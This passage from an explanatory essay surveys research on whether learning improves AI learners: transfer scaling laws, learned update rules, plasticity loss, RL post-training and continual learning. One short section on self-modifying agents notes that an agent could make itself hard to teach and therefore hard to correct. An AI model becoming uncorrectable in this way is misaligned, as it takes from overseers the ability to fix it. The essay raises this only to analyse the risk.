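They also used the formula to estimate the value of examples in the input. For a model the size of GPT-3, 300 characters of examples would multiply the effective data by 2.8. They called this estimate speculative because it treats examples in the input as if they were fine-tuning data and extends the formula far beyond the range they had measured.

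Later measurements suggest that there is a limit to what pretraining can contribute. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) fits a different formula to a model with 2.8 billion weights:

loss = (pretraining term + G) × f^(−β) + E.

Here f is the amount of fine-tuning data and E is the loss that no training can remove. The pretraining term shrinks towards zero as pretraining continues, but G, the "transfer gap", does not. If more pretraining halves the sum in brackets and β is 0.5, the model needs a quarter as much fine-tuning data to reach the same loss. Once the pretraining term is small compared with G, further pretraining hardly helps, and the model needs more data on the new task to improve.

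Pretraining matters a great deal for images too. *Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning* (2025) finds that the amount of pretraining data had the largest effect on how well models did on new visual tasks, followed by model size. The amount of fine-tuning data had a comparatively modest effect.

### Learning the update rule

In these experiments the outer update rule stayed the same. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that learned the update rule. The goal of an earlier paper, *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, was to find both what an agent should predict and how it should learn from its predictions, which researchers normally decide by hand.

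In the 2025 work, a population of agents acts in many different environments, such as video games. A second network serves as their update rule. It takes in what the agents did, what they predicted and what reward they got, and sets the targets towards which their weights move. The training program adjusts this second network so that the agents that use it learn to earn more reward.

One of the resulting rules, Disco57, outperformed human-designed rules on Atari video games, a standard test in reinforcement learning. A summary of the research, *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), gives its score as 13.86, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a human player. The rule also worked on other sets of games not used in its discovery. Disco103, which came from a more varied set of environments, performed even better. Oh and colleagues found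 that agents using the rule predicted useful things that nobody had specified, such as how random their own later choices would be.

This is direct evidence that learning can improve an update rule. It is not yet recursive self-improvement, because the agents trained with the discovered rule learn to play games, not to discover better rules. People also designed the process that trains the second network. An update rule for games may not help much with pretraining a language model, but the same approach could in principle work there.

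### Training that slows later learning

Learning can also damage a network's ability to learn new things, which researchers call *loss of plasticity*. This differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it has already learned. Dohare and colleagues showed in 2024 that loss of plasticity tends to appear after long training on changing data, and earlier in smaller networks. Most such studies used images or artificial data, so it was unclear whether language models had the same problem.

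Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, tested this with transformers of 5 to 314 million weights. They trained each network on eight languages in turn, from English to Russian, with 5 billion tokens of each, then repeated the cycle with new text. After every cycle, they trained a copy of the network on Vietnamese, measured how quickly its loss fell, and discarded the copy so that Vietnamese was always new to the network.

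At first, most of the networks got better at learning Vietnamese. The one with 314 million weights improved by more than 1.5 per cent on a measure that combines its head start with its speed. Eventually, though, every network got worse, even though the kind of training and the kind of text stayed the same. The two smallest declined right after the first cycle, and one with 83 million weights declined after the seventh.

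Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues fitted a formula for when the decline begins:

T = 0.000013 × P^0.8269,

where P is the number of weights and T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks of training. Doubling the size of a network delays the decline by about 77 per cent. For a billion weights, the formula gives 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens. That fits earlier work by Springer and colleagues, who found that models with a billion weights became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens of pretraining. They saw no consistent decline in models with 7 billion weights after 2 trillion tokens, and the formula predicts none before about 9 trillion.

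For a network with a trillion weights, the formula gives about 540 trillion tokens, which is 86 times as much text as the entire 167-language collection the researchers drew on. The largest network in the experiment was about 3,000 times smaller, so the formula may not hold at that scale. If it does, loss of plasticity is probably not a problem for pretraining the largest models, but it could still affect a system that keeps learning for many years.

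The decline happens even without abrupt changes of subject. Three small networks trained on a mix of all eight languages also lost plasticity, although one of them took 475 billion tokens instead of 320 billion to fall below its starting point. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) likewise reports that the problem is less serious when tasks change gradually.

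No single cause explains the loss. Weights often grow during training, which can make each update less effective. A change of 0.1 alters a weight of 1 by 10 per cent, but a weight of 100 by only 0.1 per cent. Some units also become almost inactive. In the network with 53 million weights, this happened to more than 95 per cent of the units in one layer. But the network with 12 million weights kept getting worse at learning Vietnamese without any further rise in inactive units. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues attribute the decline to the weights because they cleared the update rule's record of earlier steps before each new language.

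*What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) finds that raising the effective size of the updates again can restore some of the network's early ability to learn. *FIRE* (2026) reviews other methods, which partly reset the weights or keep them from drifting too far. All of these methods change the training procedure, so a system that can only learn would depend on its engineers to apply them, while a system that controls its own update rule might apply them itself.

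Pretraining on one subject can also make it harder to learn another. Hernandez and colleagues found in 2021 that when Python code was plentiful, their smallest pretrained networks never caught up with networks trained only on Python, even with 10 or 100 times as much Python as a network of that size could put to good use. They called this effect "ossification". They did not search for better training settings, which might have prevented it, and larger models might behave differently.

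### Self-chosen changes that undermine learning

A system that modifies itself could lose its ability to learn even if every change looks like an improvement. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, whose paper first had the title *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*, prove when this is possible. (None of them is the Wang who developed NARS.)

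Suppose an agent has to sort taxi rides into fair and overpriced by their distance. It begins with rules that draw a single boundary, such as "rides over 6 kilometres are overpriced", and may allow itself one more boundary whenever its results are poor. It has ten rides to learn from, but somebody labelled them by tossing a coin, so there is no pattern to learn. With one boundary, the agent gets some of the ten wrong. With nine, it can match any labels, so it gets all ten right but is still right only half the time on new rides. Each extra boundary improves its results on the ten rides or leaves them the same, so the agent has no reason to stop.

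The standard measure of this flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that a family of rules can sort in every possible way. It is 2 for rules with up to one boundary and 10 for rules with up to nine. A family is *learnable* here if, whatever the data are like, enough examples make it very likely that the learner will choose a rule close to the best one in the family. Wang and colleagues consider all the rules that an agent could reach by following its policy for changing itself. They prove that learnability is guaranteed if and only if the VC dimension of this whole collection has an upper limit.

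An agent can change its update rule and keep the guarantee. For example, if it switches to a different kind of gradient descent, it still searches the same family. The guarantee is at risk when changes keep adding to what the agent can represent. Wang and colleagues propose accepting a change only if it improves results by a set margin on data that the agent hasn't used for learning, and only if the family's size stays below a limit that depends on the number of examples.

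The theorem concerns a guarantee that must hold for every possible kind of data, so it does not show that a real agent without such a limit would stop learning. Large neural networks often do well on real data even though they are flexible enough to memorise random labels. The proof also assumes that the data always come from the same source, which is rarely true of a system that keeps learning as the world changes.

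A loss of learning ability would affect safety as well as performance. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) builds on the theorem and points out that a system also has to learn from human feedback. An agent that has made itself hard to teach would also be hard to correct.

### Schooling and intelligence

The record of learning in people is much longer, and schooling is the best-studied case. People who stay in school longer score higher on intelligence tests, but this could be because more able children stay longer. *How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combines studies of about 616,000 people in total, each using one of three methods to get around this problem.

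| What the studies compare | People | Gain per extra year of education |
|---|---|---|
| People with different amounts of education, allowing for an earlier test | 52,000 | 1.2 IQ points |
| People affected and unaffected by a change in the law on compulsory schooling | 457,000 | 2.1 IQ points |
| Children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school | 107,000 | 5.2 IQ points |

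The changes in the law provide particularly good evidence, because pupils didn't choose them. In the 1960s, for example, Norway added two years of compulsory schooling, but not everywhere at once. Men from areas that had already made the change scored higher on IQ tests when they entered military service, by about 3.7 points for each extra year of schooling.

The large gain in the last row is harder to interpret. The children were about ten years old on average, and the studies didn't follow them into adulthood. Nearly half of the tests covered material that schools teach directly, such as reading and arithmetic. The gain was 6.2 points on those tests and 3.8 on the others.

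The smallest gain in the table might be too high. An early test measures ability imperfectly, so two children with the same score can differ in ability, and the abler one will probably stay in education longer. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability* accounts for this and finds a smaller effect of higher education. But *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease* uses inherited genetic differences as a kind of natural experiment and estimates a gain of 0.16 standard deviations per year of schooling, or about 2.4 IQ points. It also finds that intelligence affects how long people stay in education.

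Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found little sign that journals had published only the favourable results. Schooling therefore very probably raises IQ test scores, and some of the gains last into old age. This doesn't yet show that schooling makes people better learners, because IQ tests mostly measure what people can do at the time, and a pupil can score higher by learning words or getting used to tests.

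Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, asked whether the gains from schooling are general. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the statistical factor behind this pattern *g*. If schooling raised g, scores should rise on all tests, and most on the ones that depend most on g. The researchers studied 1,091 Scots, most of whom had taken an intelligence test at age 11 and all of whom took ten different tests at about 70. They compared three statistical models, in which schooling affected the tests only through g, both through g and directly, or only directly.

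The third model fitted best. Schooling had direct effects on seven tests. The strongest effect was on remembering a story, where an extra year of schooling went with a gain equivalent to about two IQ points. Schooling had no clear effect on the other three tests, which all measure working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. These results support the view that schooling improves particular skills rather than general ability.

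But the evidence for this view is limited. All three models fitted the data well, and the study had only one test from childhood. The participants had also left school more than fifty years earlier, so an early general gain could have faded. Even the specific gains include some ability to learn, because one of the seven tests measures how well people memorise new pairs of words.

### Brain training

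Working-memory training is meant to improve a general ability directly. In a typical exercise, people repeat longer and longer lists of numbers backwards. Reasoning also depends on holding information in mind, so better working memory could in theory improve reasoning and most other thinking. Psychologists call such a gain *far transfer*, as opposed to *near transfer*, which is improvement on very similar tasks.

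Ritchie and colleagues cite a 2013 review by Melby-Lervåg and Hulme that combined the results of many training studies. It found that people improved on working-memory tasks and closely related ones, but the gains didn't seem to carry over to reasoning or arithmetic. A 2014 review by Karbach and Verhaeghen was more favourable, so the question was still open at that point. The negative result is plausible, because someone who practises repeating numbers may learn tricks that work only for numbers, such as grouping them into dates.

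### When learning improves the learner

The successful cases all involved varied training. Von Oswald and colleagues gave their networks a new problem every time, so the networks benefited from learning a method for finding answers rather than memorising them. Varied environments also produced the better update rule, and pretraining text covers a very wide range of subjects. Working-memory training, by contrast, repeats one kind of exercise. Schooling is more varied than that, but much of it teaches particular knowledge and skills, which may be why its clearest benefits are specific.

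Learning is therefore most likely to improve the learner when it covers many different tasks that share a method the new task can also use. Pretraining meets these conditions, so the claim that new content never changes the improver is false for language models. But variety doesn't guarantee lasting gains. With enough training, even the networks that learned eight languages became slower at learning a ninth.

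A month of training on tax law lacks that variety. A model would be more likely to become a better learner if it had to spend the month learning hundreds of unfamiliar subjects from a few examples each, as long as its weights could still change easily.

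## Post-training: new ability or better use of existing ability

Most post-training is much less varied than pretraining. Reinforcement learning, for example, has concentrated on maths and programming, where a program can check the answers. A model might therefore gain skill at this stage without getting better at learning. Or it might gain no new skill and only use what it learned in pretraining more reliably.

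### What post-training changes

Post-training can change the objective and the source of the data, but it normally keeps the architecture and gradient descent.

| Kind of training | Objective | Training text |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Predict the next token | Mostly text that people wrote |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Predict the next token | Chosen examples, from people or from another model |
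| Rejection fine-tuning | Predict the next token | The model's own answers, without the wrong ones |
| Reinforcement learning | Earn more reward | The model's own answers, right and wrong |

In GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, the model attempts each problem several times, and the training program compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. Suppose two of eight attempts are right and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so a right attempt scores (1 − 0.25)/0.43 = 1.7 and a wrong one scores (0 − 0.25)/0.43 = −0.6. Gradient descent then makes the right attempts more probable and the wrong ones less so. If all eight attempts fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

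Reinforcement learning also seems to change far fewer weights than supervised fine-tuning does. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after each stage. Reinforcement learning left 68.5 to 96 per cent of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left only 6 to 15 per cent unchanged. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model made by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, 86 per cent of the weights stayed the same through more than 8,000 training steps.

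Part of this difference comes from rounding. Models often store weights in a 16-bit format that cannot record a change smaller than about 1/256 of the weight. A weight of 0.5 would have to change by about 0.002, but a single step of reinforcement learning typically changes it by only about 0.000003. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) finds that the gradients are dense, so most weights receive small updates, and that these accumulate in a more precise copy of the weights during training. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) allows for the number format and still finds a large difference, with 36 to 92 per cent of weights unchanged after reinforcement learning and typically 0.6 to 18.8 per cent after supervised fine-tuning. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) finds that the unchanged share falls as reinforcement learning continues.

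The number of changed weights doesn't show whether an ability is new. DeepSeek-R1-Zero has 671 billion weights, so even 14 per cent of them is about 94 billion. A small change might also be enough to connect two skills the model already had.

### Success in many attempts

Researchers usually look for new abilities by giving a model many attempts at each problem, before and after training. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

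pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a base model has a 2 per cent chance of solving each problem in a test. Training raises this chance to 60 per cent on four fifths of the problems but lowers it to zero on the rest.

| Attempts (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 48% |
| 10 | 18% | 80% |
| 50 | 64% | 80% |
| 100 | 87% | 80% |

The trained model is 24 times as successful on the first attempt, but the base model overtakes it when each gets 80 attempts. Training has made the model much more reliable on most problems but unable to solve the others.

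Because p is unknown, researchers collect n attempts, count the c correct ones, and calculate the share of all possible sets of k attempts that include a correct one. If one of four attempts is correct and k is 2, three of the six possible pairs include it, so the estimate is 50 per cent. Putting p = 1/4 into the formula would give 44 per cent, and this shortcut underestimates on average.

### The case for better use

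Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They tested open models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 7 to 32 billion weights, on maths, programming and problems with images. The versions trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems when given one attempt, but the base models they were trained from overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of maths problems, the 32-billion-weight base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

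The gap widened with more training. The table shows how a Qwen model with 7 billion weights did on 821 maths problems that were not in its training set.

| Training steps | Solved at one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Yue and colleagues also checked which problems each model could solve. A base model solved 23 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, an American school competition, at least once. The trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the model it was trained from solved 19 of those. They conclude that the base model limits what the trained model can solve, and that reinforcement learning only helps it find the right answers sooner.

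They attribute this to the source of the data. The model learns from its own attempts, which nearly always resemble what it learned in pretraining, so there is rarely a new approach for training to reward. A model trained instead on a stronger model's solutions, a method called distillation, beat its base model at every number of attempts they tested. Both methods use gradient descent on the same kind of network, so the limit doesn't come from the architecture or from gradient descent alone.

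The loss of solvable problems may partly reflect too much repetition. The 450 steps in the table used 128 problems each, drawn from a training set of only 2,000, so the model trained on each problem about 29 times. In a comparison of six training algorithms, all six trained models did slightly better than the base model on MATH500, an easier test, even at 256 attempts (96.4 to 97.4 per cent, compared with 96.2). Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more reinforcement learning could eventually take a model beyond what its base model can do.

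### Building new skills from old ones

A base model's pretraining data is so large that nobody can be sure what it contains. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, therefore invented a task. They taught 25 functions that change a piece of text, each with a meaningless name such as "func_16", to a Llama model with 8 billion weights. One function removes the vowels, and another adds a reversed copy of the text to the end. Applied in turn to "taxi", they give "tx" and then "txxt".

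The model first learned each function separately, through rejection fine-tuning. In a second stage, the researchers trained different copies on single functions or chains of two, without showing them the definitions. They then tested the copies on functions that had not appeared in the second stage.

| Second stage of training | Chains of two | Chains of three |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | Below 25% | Near 0% |
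| Rejection fine-tuning on chains of two | 15% | At most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on chains of two | 64% | 27% |

The model in the first row got about 90 per cent of single functions right. If it had known how to work through a chain, and its errors were independent, it should have solved about 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent of chains of two and 73 per cent of chains of three. It solved far fewer, so it evidently lacked a method for handling chains. Reinforcement learning on chains of two supplied one. The earlier models failed mostly by ignoring part of the chain or misreading its structure, while the new model's most common mistake was to get a single function wrong.

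On chains of five, the results over many attempts were the opposite of what Yue and colleagues had found. The lead over the starting model grew from 4 points at one attempt to about 25 points at 1,024. On chains of one or two, which the starting model could often solve, the lead shrank with more attempts, as usual. Yuan and colleagues suspect that earlier studies saw no new skills because they trained and tested models on problems the base models could already solve.

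Whether a new combination is a new ability depends partly on the definition. A child who knows her times tables and how to add still has to learn long multiplication, and most people would call that a new skill. Someone could still say that a model's new combination isn't a new ability, because the model already had every part it needed.

Practising skills separately is usually not enough for a model to learn to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), models learned pairs of maths skills through reinforcement learning, often scoring above 69 per cent on each skill, but mostly failed at problems that needed both. None of their training problems required both skills, so the models were never rewarded for combining them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also reports that training on separate skills may not prepare a model for tasks that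 combine them, and finds that training on those tasks improves each skill separately as well.

The structure of a combination also affects how hard it is to learn. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, as in 95 + 18 − 14 = 99. After reinforcement learning, models could solve puzzles with more numbers than in training and with new arrangements of the steps. They learned balanced expressions such as (a + b) × (c − d) before deeply nested ones, and still struggled with expressions such as a − (b × (c + d)), where most of the operations are on the right.

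### The edge of competence

Reinforcement learning needs the model to succeed occasionally. If the model solves a problem 2 per cent of the time, the pass@k formula gives a 15 per cent chance that a group of eight attempts contains at least one success, so the model will often have something to learn from. If it solves the problem 0.01 per cent of the time, the chance is only 0.08 per cent.

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) tested how much the difficulty of the training problems matters. (This is a different Yue.) They pretrained small networks on generated word problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, so they knew exactly what the networks had seen. They counted an answer as correct only if every step was right.

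On problems of familiar length, reinforcement learning raised the success rate with one attempt but not with 128, which matches the findings of Yue and colleagues. On longer problems, it could also raise the success rate with 128 attempts, by up to 42 points. This required training the networks on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which were slightly too long for them but which they could still solve occasionally. The advantage disappeared when the training problems were much too hard.

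Zhang and colleagues conclude that the two sides had mostly studied different kinds of problems. They also place ProRL on the optimistic side. This 2025 project on prolonged reinforcement learning improved results on synthetic reasoning tasks where base models had done poorly. Zhang and colleagues suggest selecting new training problems as the model improves, because problems that were too hard at first may later become just hard enough to learn from. The base model would then limit what the model can learn in the first round, but not necessarily what it can learn over many rounds.

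Supervised training can also enable a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), a model that went straight to reinforcement learning on chains of four text functions stayed below 3 per cent. Another model reached about 40 per cent after supervised training on combined functions, and reinforcement learning then raised this to about 50. Most of the gain came from supervised training, so the failure of rejection fine-tuning in Yuan and colleagues' experiment doesn't mean that only reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that mid-training, an intermediate stage of next-token training on harder problems, made reinforcement learning more effective for the same amount of computing.

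### Choosing, improving and inventing methods

*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) looks more closely at what models learn during reinforcement learning, using arithmetic puzzles that can be solved in two ways. Suppose somebody doubles a number, adds 3 and gets 11. One can work backwards from the result, 11 − 3 = 8 and 8/2 = 4, or work forwards by writing the equation 2x + 3 = 11 and solving it. Working backwards is easier here, but working forwards is easier if the starting number is known and the result is not.

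The researchers taught some copies of a small Qwen model to solve puzzles only by working forwards, some only by working backwards, and others by both methods. All of them solved about 80 per cent of short puzzles. The copies that knew both methods did no better than the rest because they chose between them at random. After reinforcement learning on longer puzzles, the forwards-only copies levelled off at about 60 per cent and the backwards-only copies at about 50 per cent. The copies that knew both reached at least 95 per cent because they had learned which method suits which puzzle.

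No copy invented the method it had not been shown. Krishnamurthy and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning selects among existing methods and improves them, but does not create entirely new ones. They count chaining more steps together as improving an existing method, whereas Yuan and colleagues count it as a new skill, so part of this disagreement is about definitions.

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) describe models that came closer to inventing new strategies. They pretrained a transformer to simplify strings of symbols one rule at a time. During reinforcement learning, it first became more reliable at single steps, then merged several steps into valid shortcuts that it reused repeatedly. It built these shortcuts from steps it already knew, without an example to copy. A larger Qwen model showed a similar effect when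 it simplified logic circuits. After reinforcement learning, it could find short, valid solutions within 16 attempts that it had rarely produced in 1,024 attempts before.

Studies of models' internals don't agree either. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where the rewards come from an automatic check, changes which answers a model gives but not how it represents arithmetic errors internally. By contrast, *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features that had no measurable link to reasoning early in training and a clear one by the end. Both findings could be true, since a model can acquire new ways of reasoning without changing how it represents errors.

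### What many attempts can prove

A correct answer among a thousand attempts may be luck. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guesses at random has a 64 per cent chance of hitting the right one within 1,024 attempts. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest AIME questions that the models had solved. For the base model, five of six clear cases included at least one sound solution. They found the same overall pattern in programming, where guessing is nearly impossible because the code has to pass a series of tests. These results are good evidence that base models can solve many hard problems.

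Their evidence that training adds nothing is weaker, because an average can hide gains. If a model learns to solve 5 problems but loses the ability to solve 10 others, its score falls even though it has learned something. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) therefore sorts problems by how well the base model did on them. It finds that training can destroy abilities the base model had, but these losses don't rule out gains on other problems.

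*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) looked for such gains among problems that a base model had failed 256 times in a row, and found that the model could solve some of them after reinforcement learning. This could partly be chance. A model with a 0.1 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail 256 times in a row 77 per cent of the time, and would solve some of those problems in a second round without any training. But when the researchers trained the model only on problems where all eight of its attempts had failed, its overall success rate within 256 attempts rose above the base model's, which is harder to explain by chance.

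Making many attempts also helps only if someone can recognise the right one. A programmer can run 100 versions of a program through a set of tests, but a client with 100 different legal opinions still needs a good lawyer to choose between them.

The difference is much larger for long tasks. Suppose a task has ten stages that must all succeed, and nobody can check the result before the end. A model with a 60 per cent chance at each stage completes the task about once in 165 attempts, while a model with a 2 per cent chance would need about 100 million billion. If someone could check each stage separately, the weaker model would need only about 500 attempts in total, counting each try at a stage as one attempt. Training that only makes a model more reliable at short tasks can therefore make long tasks possible.

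Checking whether a base model can solve a problem at least once in many attempts is a reasonable test of whether it already had the parts of an ability, provided that somebody checks the solutions, but a poor test of what it could do in practice. Evidence so far suggests that reinforcement learning mostly makes existing abilities more reliable, and that it can build new methods out of old ones when the training problems are just hard enough. Most of this evidence comes from small open models and invented tasks, so it may understate what the leading companies achieve with far more computing power.

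### Transfer to other fields

Reinforcement learning would matter much more for general capability if a model could practise on maths and code and then do better in fields where no program can check the answers. Yuan and colleagues tested this on a small scale. They took a model that knew the basics of Countdown and trained it on chains of text functions, without further Countdown practice. Its success on puzzles with three numbers rose from about 17 to 35 per cent. Training on single text functions raised it only to about 20 per cent. The model had apparently learned something about combining steps that helped in both tasks.

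Even with this, a model that had never learned the basics of Countdown failed completely. Zhang and colleagues found a similar requirement when they moved word problems to a new setting, such as from animals in a zoo to teachers in a school. If the new setting made up 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data or less, reinforcement learning did not carry the skill over. With 1 per cent, it succeeded even on problems with 20 operations, although the pretraining examples in that setting had only two.

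Yuan and colleagues suggest that this explains why, in other researchers' work, training on logic puzzles improved results in maths, which is common in pretraining data. By the same reasoning, practice at maths should help with law only if the model already knows a good deal of law, because even a model that can derive a conclusion from ten premises has to know which statutes apply.

Transfer can also fail when the model knows the basics. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that programming skills learned through reinforcement learning carried over to problems with different settings and to combinations of familiar problems, but success stayed near zero on problems that needed a different kind of solution. In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026), models learned the intended way of reasoning on their training tasks but sometimes fell back on a less reliable one in harder, unfamiliar domains.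 Good results in the domain a model was trained in are therefore weak evidence that it will reason the same way elsewhere.

The test for a gain in general capability requires measuring how many examples a model needs to learn a new subject, but these experiments measure how well it solves new problems. The Countdown result comes closest to meeting the test. After practising chains in one task, the model doubled its success on longer puzzles in the other without practising them. Reinforcement learning did not change the update rule, but it reduced how much the model still had to learn about the next task.

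## Learning after deployment

Companies do post-training before they release a model, and gradient descent normally stops after release. The system can still learn, usually by some other mechanism, as when a coding assistant picks up a programmer's naming habits.

A deployed AI system can learn through four main mechanisms. In the notation f(w, x), w stands for the weights and x for the input. Material in the context changes x for one conversation, and notes also change x in later conversations. Weight updates during use replace w with U(w, D). In periodic retraining, the company collects data from use, runs the update rule on its own computers and releases the result as a new version. In the table, a "deep skill" is one that takes long practice to build, such as proving theorems.

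| Mechanism | Where the change sits | What writes it | How long it lasts | What it can teach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material in the context | The input | The user, or the model as it reasons | Until it drops out of the input | Facts, preferences and simple rules; people disagree about deep skills |
| Notes and other external memory | Files or a database | The model or the software around it | Until somebody deletes it | The same, if the software finds the right note |
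| Weight updates during use | The weights, or a small set of extra weights | Gradient descent or a learned rule | Until later updates overwrite it | Deep skills in principle, but so far mostly facts and simple tasks |
| Periodic retraining | The weights of the next version | The company's training program | Until a later version loses it | Deep skills, as in post-training |

### Brains and released models

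Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain's algorithms, divides a learning system into a store of information, a learning algorithm that updates it, and an inference algorithm that queries it. During a language model's pretraining, the weights are the store, and the learning algorithm is backpropagation, which calculates the slopes for gradient descent. The inference algorithm is the forward pass, a single run of the network from input to output, and only this algorithm still runs after release.

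A brain keeps learning for as long as it is in use. A surgeon's brain changes with every operation she performs, much as it changed when she learned to read. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google, describes at least two processes that turn experience into long-term memory. One stabilises new memories soon after the event, and the other replays them, partly during sleep. These processes continue throughout life.

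Behrouz and colleagues compare a released model to a person with anterograde amnesia, who remembers the distant past but can't form new long-term memories. The model is arguably more limited, because people with this condition can often still improve at a motor skill through practice, while a model with frozen weights loses the benefit of practice as soon as the practice drops out of its input.

### Whether context and notes are enough

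In June 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" that nobody would solve within the next few years, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert replied that models may not need to learn the way people do, because enough context and a good memory could serve the same purpose. *Prosaic Continual Learning* similarly argues that context and memory can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares this to how engineers built aeroplanes without working out how to flap wings. It also gives two reasons for doubt: the input will always have some limit, and finding the right information in a large store is difficult.

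Better memory clearly helps, since GPT-6 Astra scored higher on ARC-AGI-3 with the harness that preserved its reasoning. But each game in that benchmark has only a few rules to discover, so the result doesn't show that a model can learn a large and unfamiliar subject from notes.

Byrnes thinks they cannot. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, he imagines a language model whose pretraining text contained no linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices. The model is given several textbooks on the subject as input and asked questions that go beyond them. Byrnes predicts that it would fail. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices. Within a forward pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so the number of layers limits how many such steps the network can take. (In the taxi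 example, each layer carried out one step of gradient descent.) The model's weights stay the same as it reads, but a human student's brain changes over the weeks or months she needs to learn the subject, so a page that made no sense to her in the first week may be clear by the fourth.

The main objection in the comments on Byrnes's post is that a model can write down what it has worked out. Suppose it forms an idea of what a matrix is and writes an explanation suited to its own way of processing text. In the next forward pass, the early layers can take in that explanation, and the later layers can build on it. Writing would then remove the limit set by the number of layers. Byrnes answers that the explanation only adds another page to the textbook, which already explains matrices.

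Byrnes says nobody has run the experiment. The ARC-AGI-3 results count slightly against his view, because Astra wrote its notes in a shorthand it had made up and could still use them later. But the shorthand described objects and rules in a grid, which are familiar concepts. A fair test would need a subject in which many new ideas build on each other, and a model that has never encountered any of them.

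Byrnes also doubts that a model could learn how to learn by imitating a learner. Suppose a network is trained to predict the moves of a program as the program gets better at the video game Breakout over a million rounds of practice. The network, with its weights frozen, would then have to reproduce improvements that the program made by repeatedly changing its own weights. One commenter cited an experiment in which a network trained on another program's learning history improved faster than that program had. Byrnes replied that someone who watches a friend spend an hour finding a monster's weak point can then beat the monster in five minutes without having learned how to learn. The commenter accepted this for the game the network had trained on, but was less sure that it applied to the tests on other games.

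### Catastrophic forgetting

The most direct way to make learning last would be to keep running gradient descent after deployment. According to *Prosaic Continual Learning*, people who try this usually get catastrophic forgetting, or find that a day's work yields only enough useful data for very small updates.

A model with two weights is enough to show how forgetting happens. The one-weight taxi model could not learn a fare of 2 euros to get in plus 2 euros per kilometre. The two-weight model calculates fare = a + b × distance, which is exactly right when a = 2 and b = 2. Both weights start at 0, and the model trains on one receipt until it gets that fare right, then on another.

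| Training | Fare for 2 km (correct: 6.00) | Fare for 5 km (correct: 12.00) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Only the 5 km receipt | 5.08 | 12.00 |
| Then only the 2 km receipt | 6.00 | 14.03 |
| Both receipts in alternation | 6.00 | 12.00 |

Learning the 2-kilometre fare makes the model less accurate on the 5-kilometre fare it learned first. Both predictions depend on the same two weights, and the loss on the 2-kilometre receipt doesn't include the error at 5 kilometres, so nothing in gradient descent keeps that error small.

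The same two weights can hold both fares, so lack of capacity doesn't explain the loss. *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* makes the same point about real networks. Too little capacity forces a network to forget something, but networks that forget one task while learning another can typically do both if trained on both together.

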